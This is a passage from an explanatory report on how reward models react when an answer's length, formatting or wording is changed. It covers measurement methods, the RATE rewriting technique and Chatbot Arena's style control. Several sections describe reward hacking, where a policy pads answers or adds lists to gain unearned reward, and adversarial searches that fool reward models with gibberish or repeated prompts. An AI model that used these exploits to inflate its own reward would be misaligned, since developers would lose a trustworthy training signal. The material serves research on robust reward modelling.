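# How reward models respond to changes in the length, formatting and phrasing of an answer

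## Reward models and what it means to perturb their input

A reward model is a machine-learning model that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a number meant to reflect how good the answer is. Developers use this score as a stand-in for human judgement when training a language model, because people cannot rate every answer the model writes. This is part of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which became widely known with the release of ChatGPT. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divides RLHF into three steps: training a language model that can follow a user's questions, collecting human preferences and fitting a reward model to them, and adjusting the language model so that its answers score higher.

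A reward model scores an answer based only on the text, and the same content can be written in many ways. An answer about ocean animals may be one line or five paragraphs long, use plain prose or bullet points, and sound hesitant or confident. Researchers test reward models by changing the writing while keeping the substance the same, and recording whether the score changes.

### From preference pairs to a score

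The training data consist of preference pairs. Each pair contains a prompt and two answers, one that an annotator (a person, or sometimes another language model) preferred and one that the annotator rejected. The reward model usually starts as an ordinary language model. Developers add a small layer that converts the model's internal state at the end of the text into a single number, the score r.

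To get from scores to preferences, they use a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It assumes that every item has a hidden strength p, and that A beats B with probability p(A) / (p(A) + p(B)). Writing each strength as e^r gives the form that reward modelling uses:

P(A beats B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Equal scores give each answer a 50% probability of being preferred. A lead of 1 point raises that to 73%, and a lead of 3 points to 95%. Lambert stresses that only the difference between scores matters. Adding 10 to every score changes none of the probabilities, so a score means little without another to compare it with.

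Training then raises the probability of the choices annotators made. The penalty (the "loss") for each pair is −log P(chosen beats rejected), which is 0.69 when the two scores are equal, 0.05 when the chosen answer leads by 3 points, and 3.05 when it trails by 3.

This procedure gives the model no information about why an annotator chose an answer. Suppose the longer answer wins 60% of the pairs in a dataset. A model given only which answer is longer would minimize its loss by always scoring the longer one ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41 points, higher. A real reward model has the whole text as input and can do much better, but using length can still lower its loss where the rest of the text leaves the outcome uncertain. *reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) adds that preference datasets are usually small, because human judgement is expensive, and that models trained on small datasets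 easily overfit to quirks of style.

With a generative reward model, developers instead give a language model written instructions, the user's question and both answers, and the model writes a comparison that ends in a verdict, "A" or "B". Where training needs a number, they can use the probability that the model assigns to "A", as *Reward Auditor* (2025) describes. The instructions can also address style. For example, a well-known judging prompt that Lambert reprints includes an instruction not to let the length of the answers influence the decision. Such instructions don't guarantee stability, and Wu and colleagues found that both generative and score-output models lost accuracy when the wording of their inputs changed.

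Sources disagree about which design ranks answers better. Lambert writes that generative models tend to score lower on reward-model benchmarks. *RRC* (2026) reports the reverse for models trained on the same preference data, but also finds that most of the advantage disappears once the generative model has to supply scores for reinforcement learning. The paper's explanation is that the generative model was trained to compare two answers, while reinforcement learning needs it to place each answer on a scale.

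### Three answers about Schrödinger's cat

*RM-BENCH* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark for reward models, prints three answers to a question about Schrödinger's cat, the thought experiment in which a cat in a sealed box is both alive and dead until somebody looks. The public reward model URM-LLaMa-3-8B scored the answers.

| Answer | Correct? | Score |
|---|---|---|
| One sentence: the cat illustrates quantum superposition | Yes | 4.48 |
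| The same sentence with "entanglement" in place of "superposition" | No | 4.47 |
| The wrong sentence plus a closing clause on the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics | No | 4.66 |

Superposition is the idea that a system can be in two states at once. Entanglement is a link between two particles, which Schrödinger's cat does not illustrate, so changing "superposition" to "entanglement" makes the answer false.

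The correct answer leads its false twin by 0.01, and sigmoid(0.01) is 50.2%, which is a coin toss. The longer false answer leads the correct one by 0.18, which gives it a 54.5% chance of winning. The cleanest comparison is between the two false answers, since they differ only in the closing clause. That clause was worth 0.19 points. Getting the physics right was worth about 0.01. (With scores rounded to two decimals, the exact ratio means little.)

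These percentages illustrate the formula and are not the model's own estimates. In *Uncertainty-aware Reward Model*, Lou, Yan and colleagues (2024) built the URM models by further training an existing reward model to predict ratings of separate attributes such as helpfulness, coherence and verbosity. For the Llama-3 version, they added the predictions together with fixed weights. This further training did not use the Bradley-Terry loss, so a gap of 0.18 on this model's scale need not correspond to a 54.5% chance that a person would prefer the higher-scoring answer. The order of the three scores does not depend on the formula. Liu and colleagues picked this single example to make a point, and it does not show how often such reversals happen.

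### Why a small unearned bonus matters

A lead of 0.18 sounds harmless. Whether it is depends on what developers do with the score.

One common use of reward models is best-of-n sampling, which draws n answers from a language model, scores them all, and keeps the one with the highest score, whether it leads by 0.18 or by 18. Suppose that nine in ten of a model's answers about the cat are the short correct one and one in ten is the long false one. A user who takes a single answer gets the false one 10% of the time. Best-of-n returns the false answer whenever it appears among the n samples, because it scores higher. Drawing more samples, which should improve the output, therefore raises the chance of a false answer to 34% with best-of-4 and 97% with best-of-32.

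The other use is reinforcement learning. The language model in training, called the policy, writes answers to a large set of prompts. The reward model scores them, an optimiser changes the policy's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely, and the cycle repeats. Developers usually subtract a penalty, scaled by a coefficient β, for drifting away from the starting model. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) starts from the known formula for the best possible policy in this set-up. Each answer's probability is proportional to its probability under the starting model times exp(r/β), where r is the reward model's score for that answer.

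A bonus of b points therefore multiplies an answer's odds against a rival without the bonus by exp(b/β). In the cat example, suppose the long false answer starts with odds of 1 to 9. At β = 0.1, its 0.18-point lead multiplies those odds by 6, and the policy gives the false answer about 40% of the time. At β = 0.02, a value that Lamparth and colleagues used in one of their own training runs, the multiplier is about 8,100, and the policy almost never gives the correct answer. Actual training only approaches this optimum, and different reward models use different scales, so these numbers illustrate the problem rather than predict actual results.

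Under the same formula, doubling every score leaves the rankings unchanged but has the same effect on the policy as halving β. Two reward models can therefore rank every pair of answers the same way and still produce different policies, as Lamparth and colleagues point out. This means a bonus may affect training even if it never changes a ranking in a test.

A bonus for style is worse than ordinary error because it is systematic. The policy gains little when the reward model overrates a single answer by accident, but if the reward model overrates padding, the policy can pad every answer to every prompt. *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (2026) gives this as the reason to test automatic judges inside a training loop, where the optimiser can amplify even small biases. Lambert lists "verbose, confident-sounding responses" among the typical results of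 optimising a reward too far.

### Perturbation, invariance and sensitivity

A perturbation is a deliberate change to a reward model's input that should leave the correct ranking unchanged. The extra clause on the third cat answer qualifies, because an answer with "entanglement" should rank below the correct one whether or not the clause is there. Replacing "superposition" with "entanglement" is not a perturbation in this sense, because it makes a right answer wrong and should therefore change the ranking.

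The two edits test different properties. Invariance means that the score stays the same when the meaning does. Wu and colleagues write it as RM(x, y) ≈ RM(x̃, ỹ), where x is the prompt, y is the answer, and the tildes mark the altered versions. Taken strictly, this requirement is too demanding, since few edits leave quality exactly equal. For example, wrapping an answer in quotation marks keeps its meaning but arguably worsens its style, so a slightly lower score would be fair. Wu and colleagues therefore mostly compare rankings. If both answers in a pair are put in quotation marks, the better one should still score higher.

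Sensitivity means that the score changes when the meaning changes in a way that matters. When a reward model compares an answer with its altered copy, the Bradley-Terry probability that one is better should be near 50% if only the style differs, and near 100% for the better version if the substance differs. By this standard, the cat model was off by about 5 percentage points on invariance (54.7% for the padded copy) and by almost 50 on sensitivity.

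A reward model needs both invariance to style and sensitivity to errors. A model that scores every answer zero is perfectly invariant but misses every error. A model whose score changes with every comma would probably catch the wrong word about the cat, but it would also give the policy many stylistic bonuses to exploit. Which answer scores higher depends on the relative size of the two effects. If the factual error had lowered the score by 2 points, a 0.19-point bonus for padding would not have changed the order of the answers, so a test that finds a bonus for style does not by itself show that bad answers score higher than good ones.

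Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, put the distinction in causal terms. They divide the attributes of an answer into those that determine its quality, such as factuality and relevance, and those that only tend to accompany preferred answers in the data, such as length and formatting. They assume that the true reward depends only on the question and the first group, so once those are fixed, the second group gives no further information about quality. They also assume that the second group is far larger and that nobody has a full list of it, which is a problem for testers because they can only perturb the features they have thought of. The division is an idealisation, since formatting can be part of an answer's quality. For example, numbered steps may well help a reader follow a recipe.

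Terminology varies between papers. *DynaCF* (2026), for instance, defines a "sensitivity" score that rises when surface-only edits change a model's preferences, so a high score is a fault. In this report, sensitivity always means the desired response to a change in substance.

### Hand-made and searched changes

Most perturbations are hand-made, meaning that a researcher writes a rule (add a closing sentence, remove the bold text, reword the answer) and applies it in the same way to every reward model under test. Wu and colleagues use only hand-made perturbations, and they expect that changes learned against a specific model would do more damage.

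Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) ran such a search in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*. They used reinforcement learning to train a language model to write answers that one reward model, the target, scores very high and a second scores very low, because they expected a large disagreement to mark a bad answer that the target overrates. They tested this on three leading reward models and had people compare the results with ordinary answers. The attack succeeded if the target scored the answer from the search higher than the ordinary one but the human judge thought it was worse. This happened in 79% to 100% of cases, depending on the target. A smaller search, which tried 100 synonym substitutions per answer and kept the one that raised the score most, succeeded in 13% to 20%. The samples were small, at 50 per method, but the gap is far too wide to be explained by sample size.

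The three target models had different weaknesses. One gave high scores to answers that repeated the prompt, another to long answers with gibberish in the middle, and the third to text without punctuation. Attacks on one model barely worked on the others, so changes found by search are poorly suited to comparing reward models. A hand-made change tests every model on the same thing and can stay close to the way people and language models ordinarily write.

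Search also finds failures that nobody would think to test by hand. In *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) found that a top-ranked reward model gave low scores to random strings of text but scored gibberish found by search above answers from GPT-5. Reinforcement learning also searches for answers that one particular reward model scores highly, so a good result on hand-made perturbations does not rule out a weakness that training would find. A bad result is more informative because it shows how a policy could raise its score just by writing differently.

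## How the effect of a perturbation is measured

A raw score shift is the altered answer's score minus the original's. For example, adding a closing clause to the false answer about Schrödinger's cat raised its score by 0.19 points. Researchers either average these shifts over many answers or count how often a perturbation changes which of two answers ranks higher. The same reward model can look fragile on one measure and robust on the other.

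### Score shifts and their scale

The significance of a 0.19 shift depends on the model's scale. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2025) prints examples in which the public reward model FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM-v0.1 gives film reviews scores from −7.6 to −5.1, so a shift of 0.19 is minor. Another public model, ArmoRM, gives ordinary answers scores from about 0.04 to 0.17, so the same shift is larger than the whole range.

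The zero point is also arbitrary, since adding a constant to every score does not change the Bradley-Terry probabilities. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) notes that this constant can differ between prompts. It cancels out of a score shift when the prompt stays the same, but if a perturbation also rewords the prompt, part of the shift may come from the constant rather than the answer.

One remedy is to map every score to the same range, from 0 to 1, with the sigmoid function, as Wu and colleagues do when they compare raw scores. However, the sigmoid shrinks changes between extreme scores more than changes near zero. An increase of 2 in the raw score becomes 0.46 when the score moves from −1 to 1, but only 0.002 when it moves from −8 to −6.

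The more common remedy is a standardised shift, Cohen's d. In its paired form, it is the average shift divided by the standard deviation of the shifts, so the model's unit drops out. *Reward Under Attack* (2026) gives the figures needed to calculate it for two process reward models, which score the steps of a mathematical solution:

| Edit | Model | Average shift | Standard deviation | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
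| Wordier text | Qwen2.5-Math-PRM | −0.01 | 0.02 | −0.5 |
| Wordier text | Skywork-o1-Open-PRM | −0.03 | 0.06 | −0.5 |
| Hallucinated content | Qwen2.5-Math-PRM | −0.78 | 0.35 | −2.2 |
| Hallucinated content | Skywork-o1-Open-PRM | −0.15 | 0.30 | −0.5 |

Wordiness lowered the score by three times as many points in the Skywork model as in the Qwen model, but the standardised shift, d, is the same. The d values are rough because the inputs have only two decimals. In the Skywork model, harmless wordiness and hallucinated content both have a d of −0.5, although the hallucinations lowered the score five times as much. Paired d depends on a shift's consistency as well as its size, so a tiny shift that occurs every time can produce a large value. Another version of Cohen's d divides by the spread of the scores themselves, so values from different papers may not be comparable.

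Averages can also hide large shifts, because rises and falls cancel. When *Reward Under Attack* reordered the text, the Qwen model's average shift was only −0.03, but the standard deviation was 0.08. Individual scores therefore moved much further than the average, probably in both directions.

### Flips and ranking accuracy

Suppose the chosen answer in a preference pair outscores the rejected one by a margin m. A perturbation shifts the chosen answer's score by c and the rejected answer's by d′, so the new margin is m + c − d′. The ranking flips when d′ − c is greater than m. It stays the same if both scores fall by 2 points, and if the margin is wide, it can stay the same even when the shifts are very unequal. Rankings can therefore hold while scores change, as Wu and colleagues found for some of their rewordings.

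*Do Image-Text Metrics Respect Semantic Invariances?* (2026), a study of automatic evaluators for images and their captions, turns this condition into a probability. It draws two shifts at random from all those a perturbation caused and calculates how likely the first minus the second is to exceed the margin. The average shift cancels out because it is part of both draws, so only the spread matters. For example, if shifts follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.05, a pair with a margin of 0.05 flips 24% of the time, and a pair with a margin of 0.2 flips 0.2% of the time. The calculation treats the two shifts as independent, so flips are rarer than it predicts if the scores of answers to the same prompt tend to move together.

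Papers more often report the drop in ranking accuracy, which is the accuracy on the original pairs minus the accuracy on the altered ones. Flips in opposite directions cancel here too. If a model ranks 80 of 100 pairs correctly and a perturbation reverses ten correct rankings and ten incorrect ones, the drop is zero even though 20 rankings have changed. Wu and colleagues define robustness as keeping every ranking the same, but they report the accuracy drop, which is a more lenient measure. The drop also depends on the starting accuracy, since a model that ranks at random has no accuracy above chance to lose.

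Accuracy also doesn't change when a margin shrinks without crossing zero. If the chosen answer's lead falls from 3 points to 0.1, for example, its Bradley-Terry probability of winning falls from 95% to 52%. *Reward Auditor* therefore measures the loss in that probability for each pair and reports the paired Cohen's d of these losses. To test whether the overall loss could be due to chance, it randomly reverses the signs of the individual changes many times and counts how often the result is at least as bad as the observed one.

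The test flags a perturbation only when it makes the model less confident in the right answer. For one of the 26 models in the audit, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, replacing words with synonyms in chat answers gave a d of 0.449, which the test flagged. Putting the answers into Markdown gave a d of −0.489, which the test did not flag because the model became more confident in the right answer. This second shift is larger and may be harmless, but a reader who looks only at flagged results would miss how much formatting affects this model.

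Some evidence suggests that this measure predicts what happens in training. *Reward Auditor* picked five reward models with low measured risk and five with high, and used each to train one policy on clean data and another on perturbed data. GPT-5 then compared the two policies' answers. The higher a reward model's risk, the worse the policy trained on perturbed data did against the clean one, with a rank correlation of −0.881. Choosing models from the two extremes tends to make a correlation look stronger than it would be across ordinary models.

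### Changing one answer or both

All of these results depend on which answers the tester alters. Suppose a hypothetical reward model adds exactly 1.5 points to any answer that ends with a summary, regardless of quality. The table gives the chosen answer's lead in four invented preference pairs.

| Pair | Original | Summary on both | Summary on rejected only | Summary on chosen only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
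| A | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0.5 | 3.5 |
| B | 1.2 | 1.2 | −0.3 | 2.7 |
| C | 0.8 | 0.8 | −0.7 | 2.3 |
| D | 0.3 | 0.3 | −1.2 | 1.8 |
| Ranking accuracy | 100% | 100% | 25% | 100% |

Adding a summary to both answers (a two-sided perturbation) doesn't change the model's accuracy, so the model looks perfectly robust. Adding it only to the chosen answers doesn't change the accuracy either, because the extra reward the model gives for a summary then favours the correct ranking. When the summary is added only to the rejected answers, the model ranks just one pair in four correctly.

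A two-sided test can't detect a bonus that every answer receives equally. This is a serious limitation when studying what a policy could exploit, because during training the policy's answers with summaries compete against its answers without them. Two-sided tests are better suited to checking whether the model can still tell good answers from bad when both are written in an unusual way. If typos in both answers shrank every good answer's lead over the bad one to almost nothing, a two-sided test would show it directly.

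Most of Wu and colleagues' perturbations are two-sided, but for Python code they used both designs. In one version, the comment "# bad" follows every line of both programs. In the other, "# bad" follows each line of the correct program and "# good" follows each line of the wrong one, so the labels contradict the programs' actual correctness. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) lengthened only the correct answer and compared it with the unchanged wrong answer, so that a penalty for length would lower accuracy and a bonus would raise it.

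### Why sorting existing answers is not enough

Long answers differ from short ones in other ways, so comparing the average scores of existing long and short answers does not isolate the effect of length, though it takes less work than altering answers. Reber and colleagues call this comparison the naive estimator. Suppose a reward model gives 2 points for a worked example and nothing for length. If 80% of the long answers contain a worked example and only 30% of the short ones do, the long answers will score 1 point higher on average, and the naive estimator will show a length bias that the model does not have.

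In real data, many other features vary with length. Lamparth and colleagues collect evidence that longer answers in preference data tend to be more sycophantic (telling users what they want to hear) and to express more confidence. They also cite a study in which automatic graders scored answers against checklists. Items that required something to be present carried 90.2% of the weight, and longer answers satisfied more of them.

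Researchers want to measure the treatment effect, the average change in reward when one attribute of an answer changes and nothing else does. In symbols, it is E[R(X, Y(1)) − R(X, Y(0))], where R is the reward, X is the prompt, and Y(1) and Y(0) are the same answer with and without the attribute. The two versions form a counterfactual pair. Researchers can also use these pairs to calculate simple measures such as skew (how often the model scores the altered version higher) and miscalibration (how often its choice differs from that of most people).

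The measured effect depends on which answers the tester starts with. In *RewardExplainer*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) test a feature by adding it to the lower-scoring answer of a pair and removing it from the higher-scoring one. One of their prompts asks whether a MacBook has three or four legs. Adding a clarification of the question to the lower-scoring answer, which claimed that a MacBook has four legs, raised its score by 5.562. Removing the clarification from the higher-scoring answer lowered its score by only 0.328. Reber and colleagues distinguish the average effect among answers that already have the feature from the average effect among answers that lack it, and do not expect the two to be equal in general.

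### What a rewrite changes besides its target

Usually only one answer in a counterfactual pair already exists, so researchers have to produce the other. For an attribute like tone or length, they usually use a language model, which tends to change more than the requested attribute.

In another example from He and colleagues, the prompt was "Why can cattle fly?", and the weaker answer said both that cattle have wings or the ability to fly and that they can't fly naturally. The rewriting model had to make the answer more direct, so it added "No—cattle cannot fly" at the front. The score rose from 0.297 to 3.031. Some of that increase may be due to directness, but the rewrite also added a clear, correct statement to a muddled answer.

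Narrow instructions do not reliably prevent this. Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, gave three commercial language models 86 student essays and asked for several kinds of edits. Even when told to correct only the grammar, the models changed the meaning significantly. One essay concluded that "perhaps America is not ready" for self-driving cars, and the grammar edit dropped the "perhaps". The models also saw an expert's feedback on each essay, which may have encouraged some of the larger changes. The edits moved the essays in a common direction, whereas students' own revisions were smaller and more varied. That shared direction is a bigger problem for measurement, because errors that all point the same way don't average out in a larger sample.

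*VoirDire* (2026), a method for combining the verdicts of several automatic judges, separates the difference between an answer and its rewrite into the intended change, accidental changes to quality, other unrequested changes, and noise. The last three can be nonzero but must be small relative to the intended change.

It is hard to check automatically whether a rewrite has kept the original meaning. In *Same Change, Different Meaning*, Kaliutau (2026) made a single change to how certain, frequent or precise a claim was, across 80 topics, and asked four judge models whether the meaning had survived. The judges wrongly approved the change 23 to 60 percentage points more often when the surrounding text had also been reworded. A short checklist of the claims to compare reduced wrong approvals by 24 to 76 points. A model's simple confirmation that a rewrite "means the same" is therefore weak evidence.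 *Reward Under Attack* added a manual review to its automatic check.

### Rewriting twice

RATE (Rewrite-based Attribute Treatment Estimator), the method of Reber and colleagues, accepts that rewrites are imperfect and tries to cancel the errors. It works as follows:

1. Take a set of answers and label each one as having the attribute or lacking it.
2. Ask a language model to rewrite each answer so that the label reverses, and to change nothing else. Reber and colleagues used GPT-4o.
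3. Ask the same model to rewrite the result back, so that the original label returns.
4. Score both rewrites. Subtract the score of the version without the attribute from the score of the version with it, and ignore the score of the original.
5. Average these differences over all the answers.

The worked example uses an attribute that shouldn't matter, whether a film review starts with a vowel. The original begins "It wsa great to see smoe of my favorite stasr" and scores −7.6. GPT-4o rewrites it to begin with "Great" and, without being asked, corrects the typos, and the score rises to −5.6. The second rewrite begins with "It was great", still has no typos, and also scores −5.6.

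Comparing the original with the first rewrite gives −7.6 − (−5.6) = −2.0, which would suggest that the reward model heavily penalises opening vowels. Comparing the two rewrites gives −5.6 − (−5.6) = 0. The results differ because the rewrites also correct typos. Let a be the true effect of the vowel and e the effect of correcting the typos. Relative to a review with typos and no opening vowel, the original scores a, the first rewrite e, and the second a + e. The first comparison therefore gives a − e, while the second gives (a + e) − e = a.

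Rewriting an answer a second time to restore its original label also provides a check on the rewriter. The original and the second rewrite have the same label, so their scores should match if nothing else changed. When Reber and colleagues tested this with positive and negative sentiment, the originals and second rewrites had visibly different score distributions.

### When the errors do not cancel

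Reber and colleagues prove that RATE gives the right answer on average under two assumptions. They don't claim that rewriters and reward models always meet these assumptions.

The first assumption is that the rewriter makes the same unrequested changes whichever direction the rewrite goes. Typo correction fits this assumption well, since GPT-4o corrects typos either way. The assumption can be harder to meet when the rewrite changes sentiment. One answer in the data lists what a degree in criminal justice is able to provide. To make it negative, GPT-4o changed this to what the degree is "unable to" provide, and the second rewrite reversed the claim again. ArmoRM scored the original 0.107, the negative rewrite 0.039 and the second rewrite 0.109. Comparing the negative rewrite with the original gives an effect of 0.068, and comparing it with the second rewrite gives 0.070, so the second rewrite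 corrected nothing. Both figures mix the effect of a negative tone with the effect of reversing what the answer claims.

Length has the same problem, because a longer answer has to contain something extra. If every lengthening adds a fact worth 0.5 points and every shortening removes one, RATE will report an effect of 0.5 even if the reward model's scores don't depend on length itself. He and colleagues found signs of such asymmetry in a test on 50 pairs. When they only asked a model to add or remove a feature, an automatic judge gave the additions 9.38 out of 10 for clean editing and the removals 7.97. Telling the model exactly which passages to edit, and dropping features that did not clearly separate the two answers, raised the scores to 9.60 and 9.32.

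The second assumption is that the unrequested changes add a fixed amount to the reward, whatever the attribute. This fails if, for example, a reward model gives 1 point for a formal tone only in text without typos, and every answer in the dataset is full of typos. The true effect of tone on those answers is 0, but RATE reports 1 because it compares two rewrites without typos. This is strictly an error, but 1 may be the more useful number for estimating what a policy could gain, because language models rarely make typos.

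### Tests with a known answer

Reber and colleagues tested RATE on cases where they knew roughly what the effect should be. In the first, they added typos only to film reviews that start with a vowel and increased the share of misspelled words step by step. Starting with a vowel should still have had almost no effect on FsfairX's scores. The naive estimator and the single rewrite both gave increasingly negative effects as the typos increased, while RATE's estimate stayed near zero. This case fits RATE's assumptions unusually well, so it shows that the correction can work but not how often it will.

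The second experiment used a sentiment classifier as a reward model. The classifier scores how positive a film review is, so length should hardly affect it. The researchers selected samples of about 9,000 reviews, raising the share of positive reviews that were long from half in the first sample to all in the last. The naive estimate changed strongly as this share rose. The single-rewrite estimate stayed fairly close to zero but drifted downwards, and the RATE estimate remained stable. The second rewrite helped less here, and most of the improvement came from the first.

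Reber and colleagues then applied RATE to leading public reward models, for which the true effects are unknown. The estimated effect of length was much smaller than in the naive comparison, and they conclude that reported length bias may be mainly an artefact of naive evaluation. One answer about video games shows how the estimate can shrink. The original was short, casual and largely without capital letters. Lengthening it raised ArmoRM's score from 0.117 to 0.155, but shortening it again lowered the score only to 0.147. Comparing the original with the longer version would put the effect of length at 0.038 points. RATE compares the two rewrites instead, which puts the effect at 0.007. Most of the gain remained after the shortening, so it probably came from the tidier prose.

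The company NCSOFT built a reward model to correct several biases in FsfairX, including a preference for length. By RATE's estimates, the new model reduced the length bias less than it first appeared to, and it may have started to penalise complexity.

A policy may still gain reward by writing more even when the treatment effect for length is small. RATE tries to remove the effect of things that accompany length, such as extra detail or a more confident tone, but a policy can add those along with the words. The average effect can also be near zero because longer answers earn a bonus on some prompts and a penalty on others. Reber and colleagues say it is unclear how an effect measured on a reward model carries over to the language model trained with it.

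## When a preference for style counts as an error

Tests that perturb an answer assume that the edit doesn't change the answer's quality and that a good reward depends only on quality. If so, a good reward model gives both versions the same score, and any difference is an error. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) apply this standard in *From Lists to Emojis*. They took answers that contained a feature such as bold text, a list or an emoji, removed the feature, and counted how often a model preferred the original. They write that an unbiased model should do so close to 50% of the time.

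*Beyond Reward Hacking* (2025) formally defines the standard as invariance to spurious factors such as length. Checking this directly requires pairs of answers that differ only in length, which the paper describes as very hard to make. It therefore uses a weaker condition, that scores be statistically independent of the spurious factor. Every invariant model meets this condition, but meeting it does not prove that a model is invariant.

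Both premises of the argument can fail.

### Edits that change quality

Numbering the steps for resetting a router improves the answer without changing its words, because it helps readers find their place after each step. Numbering the sentences of a condolence letter makes the letter worse. A reward model that gave the numbered and unnumbered versions the same score would be wrong in both cases.

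Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, describe the same problem for conciseness. They write the reward as β(z − γ)², where z is how concise the answer is and γ is the ideal for the task, which is higher for a summary than for a story. Suppose β is −1 (it must be negative for the reward to peak at the ideal) and γ is 8 for summaries and 3 for stories. Padding that lowers conciseness from 6 to 5 changes a summary's reward from −4 to −9 and a story's from −9 to −4. The average change is zero, even though the padding made the summary worse and the story better.

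Text that makes an answer longer can also add useful information. If a rewriter lengthens an answer about ibuprofen by adding that people with stomach ulcers should avoid it, the longer answer deserves the higher score. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) contains a similar example. The short answer says that exercise improves heart health, strengthens muscles and reduces stress. The long one is wordier, but it also mentions jogging, cycling, resistance training and a minimum of 30 minutes a day. Only the long answer includes how much to exercise, so preferring it is not clearly a mistake.

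Edits can lower quality too. To make an answer vaguer, the same paper replaces a claim about visceral fat, inflammation and diabetes risk with the statement that exercise "helps with weight" and "supports health". This edit removes substance, so a good model should prefer the original nearly every time, and a 50% split would be an error.

### Whether readers' taste belongs in the reward

The premise that only quality matters is harder to assess, because people disagree about whether style is part of quality. *Debiasing Online Preference Learning via Preference Feature Preservation* (2025) treats style as one of five dimensions of human preference, alongside tone, harmlessness, background knowledge and informativeness. Style here includes clarity, conciseness and format. The method uses GPT-4o to identify which of these features probably led annotators to their choices, so that training can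 preserve those preferences.

*EVALUESTEER* (2025) tests whether reward models can follow the style preferences of individual users, so a model that ignored style completely would fail. Some reward models favoured cold, hard-to-read answers even when the user preferred a warmer style, which counts as an error because the models adapted too little to the user. The models also gave style too much weight, tending to follow it when a user's values and style preferences pointed to different answers.

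The best-known attempt to separate the two comes from Chatbot Arena, a public site where users compare answers from two anonymous language models and vote for one. The site ranks the models with the Bradley-Terry formula. In August 2024 its operators added the style of the two answers to that formula, as LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) explains:

P(A beats B) = sigmoid(β_A − β_B + γ · z)

The β terms are the strengths of the two language models, z holds the style differences, and γ holds the weights of those differences, estimated from the votes. Each difference is calculated as (A − B) / (A + B) and is then normalised. Dividing by the sum means that answers of 500 and 520 tokens (the word fragments that language models process) count as almost equal, while answers of 20 and 40 tokens count as very different.

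| Feature | Weight when controlling for length and markdown | Weight when controlling for markdown only |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.249 | – |
| Lists | 0.031 | 0.111 |
| Headers | 0.024 | 0.044 |
| Bold text | 0.019 | 0.056 |

When two models are equally strong, a one-unit increase in length on the normalised scale gives an answer a 56% chance of winning, and the same increase in lists gives it a 51% chance. Adding length to the formula cut the weight for lists by almost three quarters, so most of the apparent preference for lists came from lists appearing more often in longer answers. Controlling for style moved GPT-4o-mini from 6th place to 11th and Grok-2-mini from 6th to 18th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th.

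These weights show what voters reward, but not whether they are wrong to reward it. LMSYS says that people care about an answer's style as well as its content. It also warns that a step-by-step explanation can make an answer both longer and better, in which case controlling for length removes credit the model earned.

In a follow-up analysis, Chatbot Arena added emojis and emotional tone to the formula. Positive answers did well and neutral ones did badly. An experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick was among the models that dropped in the rankings. Meta had customised it "to optimize for human preference", according to a site statement reproduced by Willison (2025). Very negative answers beat neutral ones 54% of the time, probably because some users had asked the model to make fun of them. The value of a tone therefore depends on the request. It can also depend on the product. In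 August 2025 the operators stopped controlling for style by default on their search leaderboard because style had different effects there, according to LMArena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2025).

Zhang and colleagues reply that format preferences cause trouble in training even if they are a real part of human taste, because a policy can add a list far more easily than it can improve its content, and so it will add lists. This is a good objection to a reward that favors lists on every prompt. Suppose readers want a list on 60% of prompts and prose on the other 40%. A reward model that always prefers lists matches their preference most of the time, but a policy trained on it may write lists everywhere, including on the 40% of prompts where readers want prose. If the reward model could distinguish the two kinds of prompt, overusing lists would not raise the policy's reward, so the objection doesn't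 show that a reward should ignore style.

### Asking people about the same pairs

Another standard is human preference, which means researchers don't have to decide in advance which version should win. They show people the same counterfactual pairs and count the reward model as wrong when it disagrees with their choices. Bharadwaj and colleagues did this for five features common in text written by language models: length, structure (mainly lists), jargon, sycophancy and vagueness.

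They used 100 questions per feature. For length, structure and jargon, they took single-sentence questions from Chatbot Arena. Testing for sycophancy requires questions that express an opinion, so they generated ones like "Isn't modern art just lazy compared to classical techniques?" For vagueness, they took 78 questions about language-processing research from an existing dataset and generated 22 more. GPT-4o wrote the answers and rewrote each one twice, following the RATE method.

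Three people judged each pair or called it a tie, and the majority decided. Crowd workers in the United States and the United Kingdom judged the pairs for four of the five features. The vagueness pairs required specialist knowledge, so three of the paper's authors judged them. They knew what the study was about and could probably recognise the vague answers, so this is the least independent of the five human baselines.

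For each pair i, let s be 1 if the model scores the perturbed version higher and 0 otherwise, and let h be 1 if most people prefer the perturbed version and 0 otherwise. Over N pairs:

skew = (1/N) Σ sᵢ

human skew = (1/N) Σ hᵢ

miscalibration = (1/N) Σ |sᵢ − hᵢ|

By this standard, a model's skew should ideally equal the human skew, and its miscalibration should be zero. Matching the human skew is not enough, because a model can do that and still disagree with people about every pair. This happens if, out of four pairs, the model prefers the perturbed version in pairs 1 and 2 and people prefer it in pairs 3 and 4, which gives both a skew of 50%.

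The paper tested four reward models with 2 to 27 billion parameters. The table shows their average results. The last column, calculated from the two skews, gives the miscalibration to expect if the models' choices were unrelated to people's choices on the same pairs.

| Feature | Model skew | Human skew | Miscalibration | Expected if unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structure | 89.5% | about the same | about 15% | 19% |
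| Length | 60.1% | 33.7% | under 44% | 53% |
| Jargon | 47.5% | 20.9% | over 50% | 49% |
| Sycophancy | slightly below human | about 50% | 40.6% | 50% |
| Vagueness | about 61% | much lower | over 50% | – |

(The paper gives the miscalibration for structure as about 15% in one place and 12.6% in another. The limit for length follows from the other figures and the overall average of 39.4%.)

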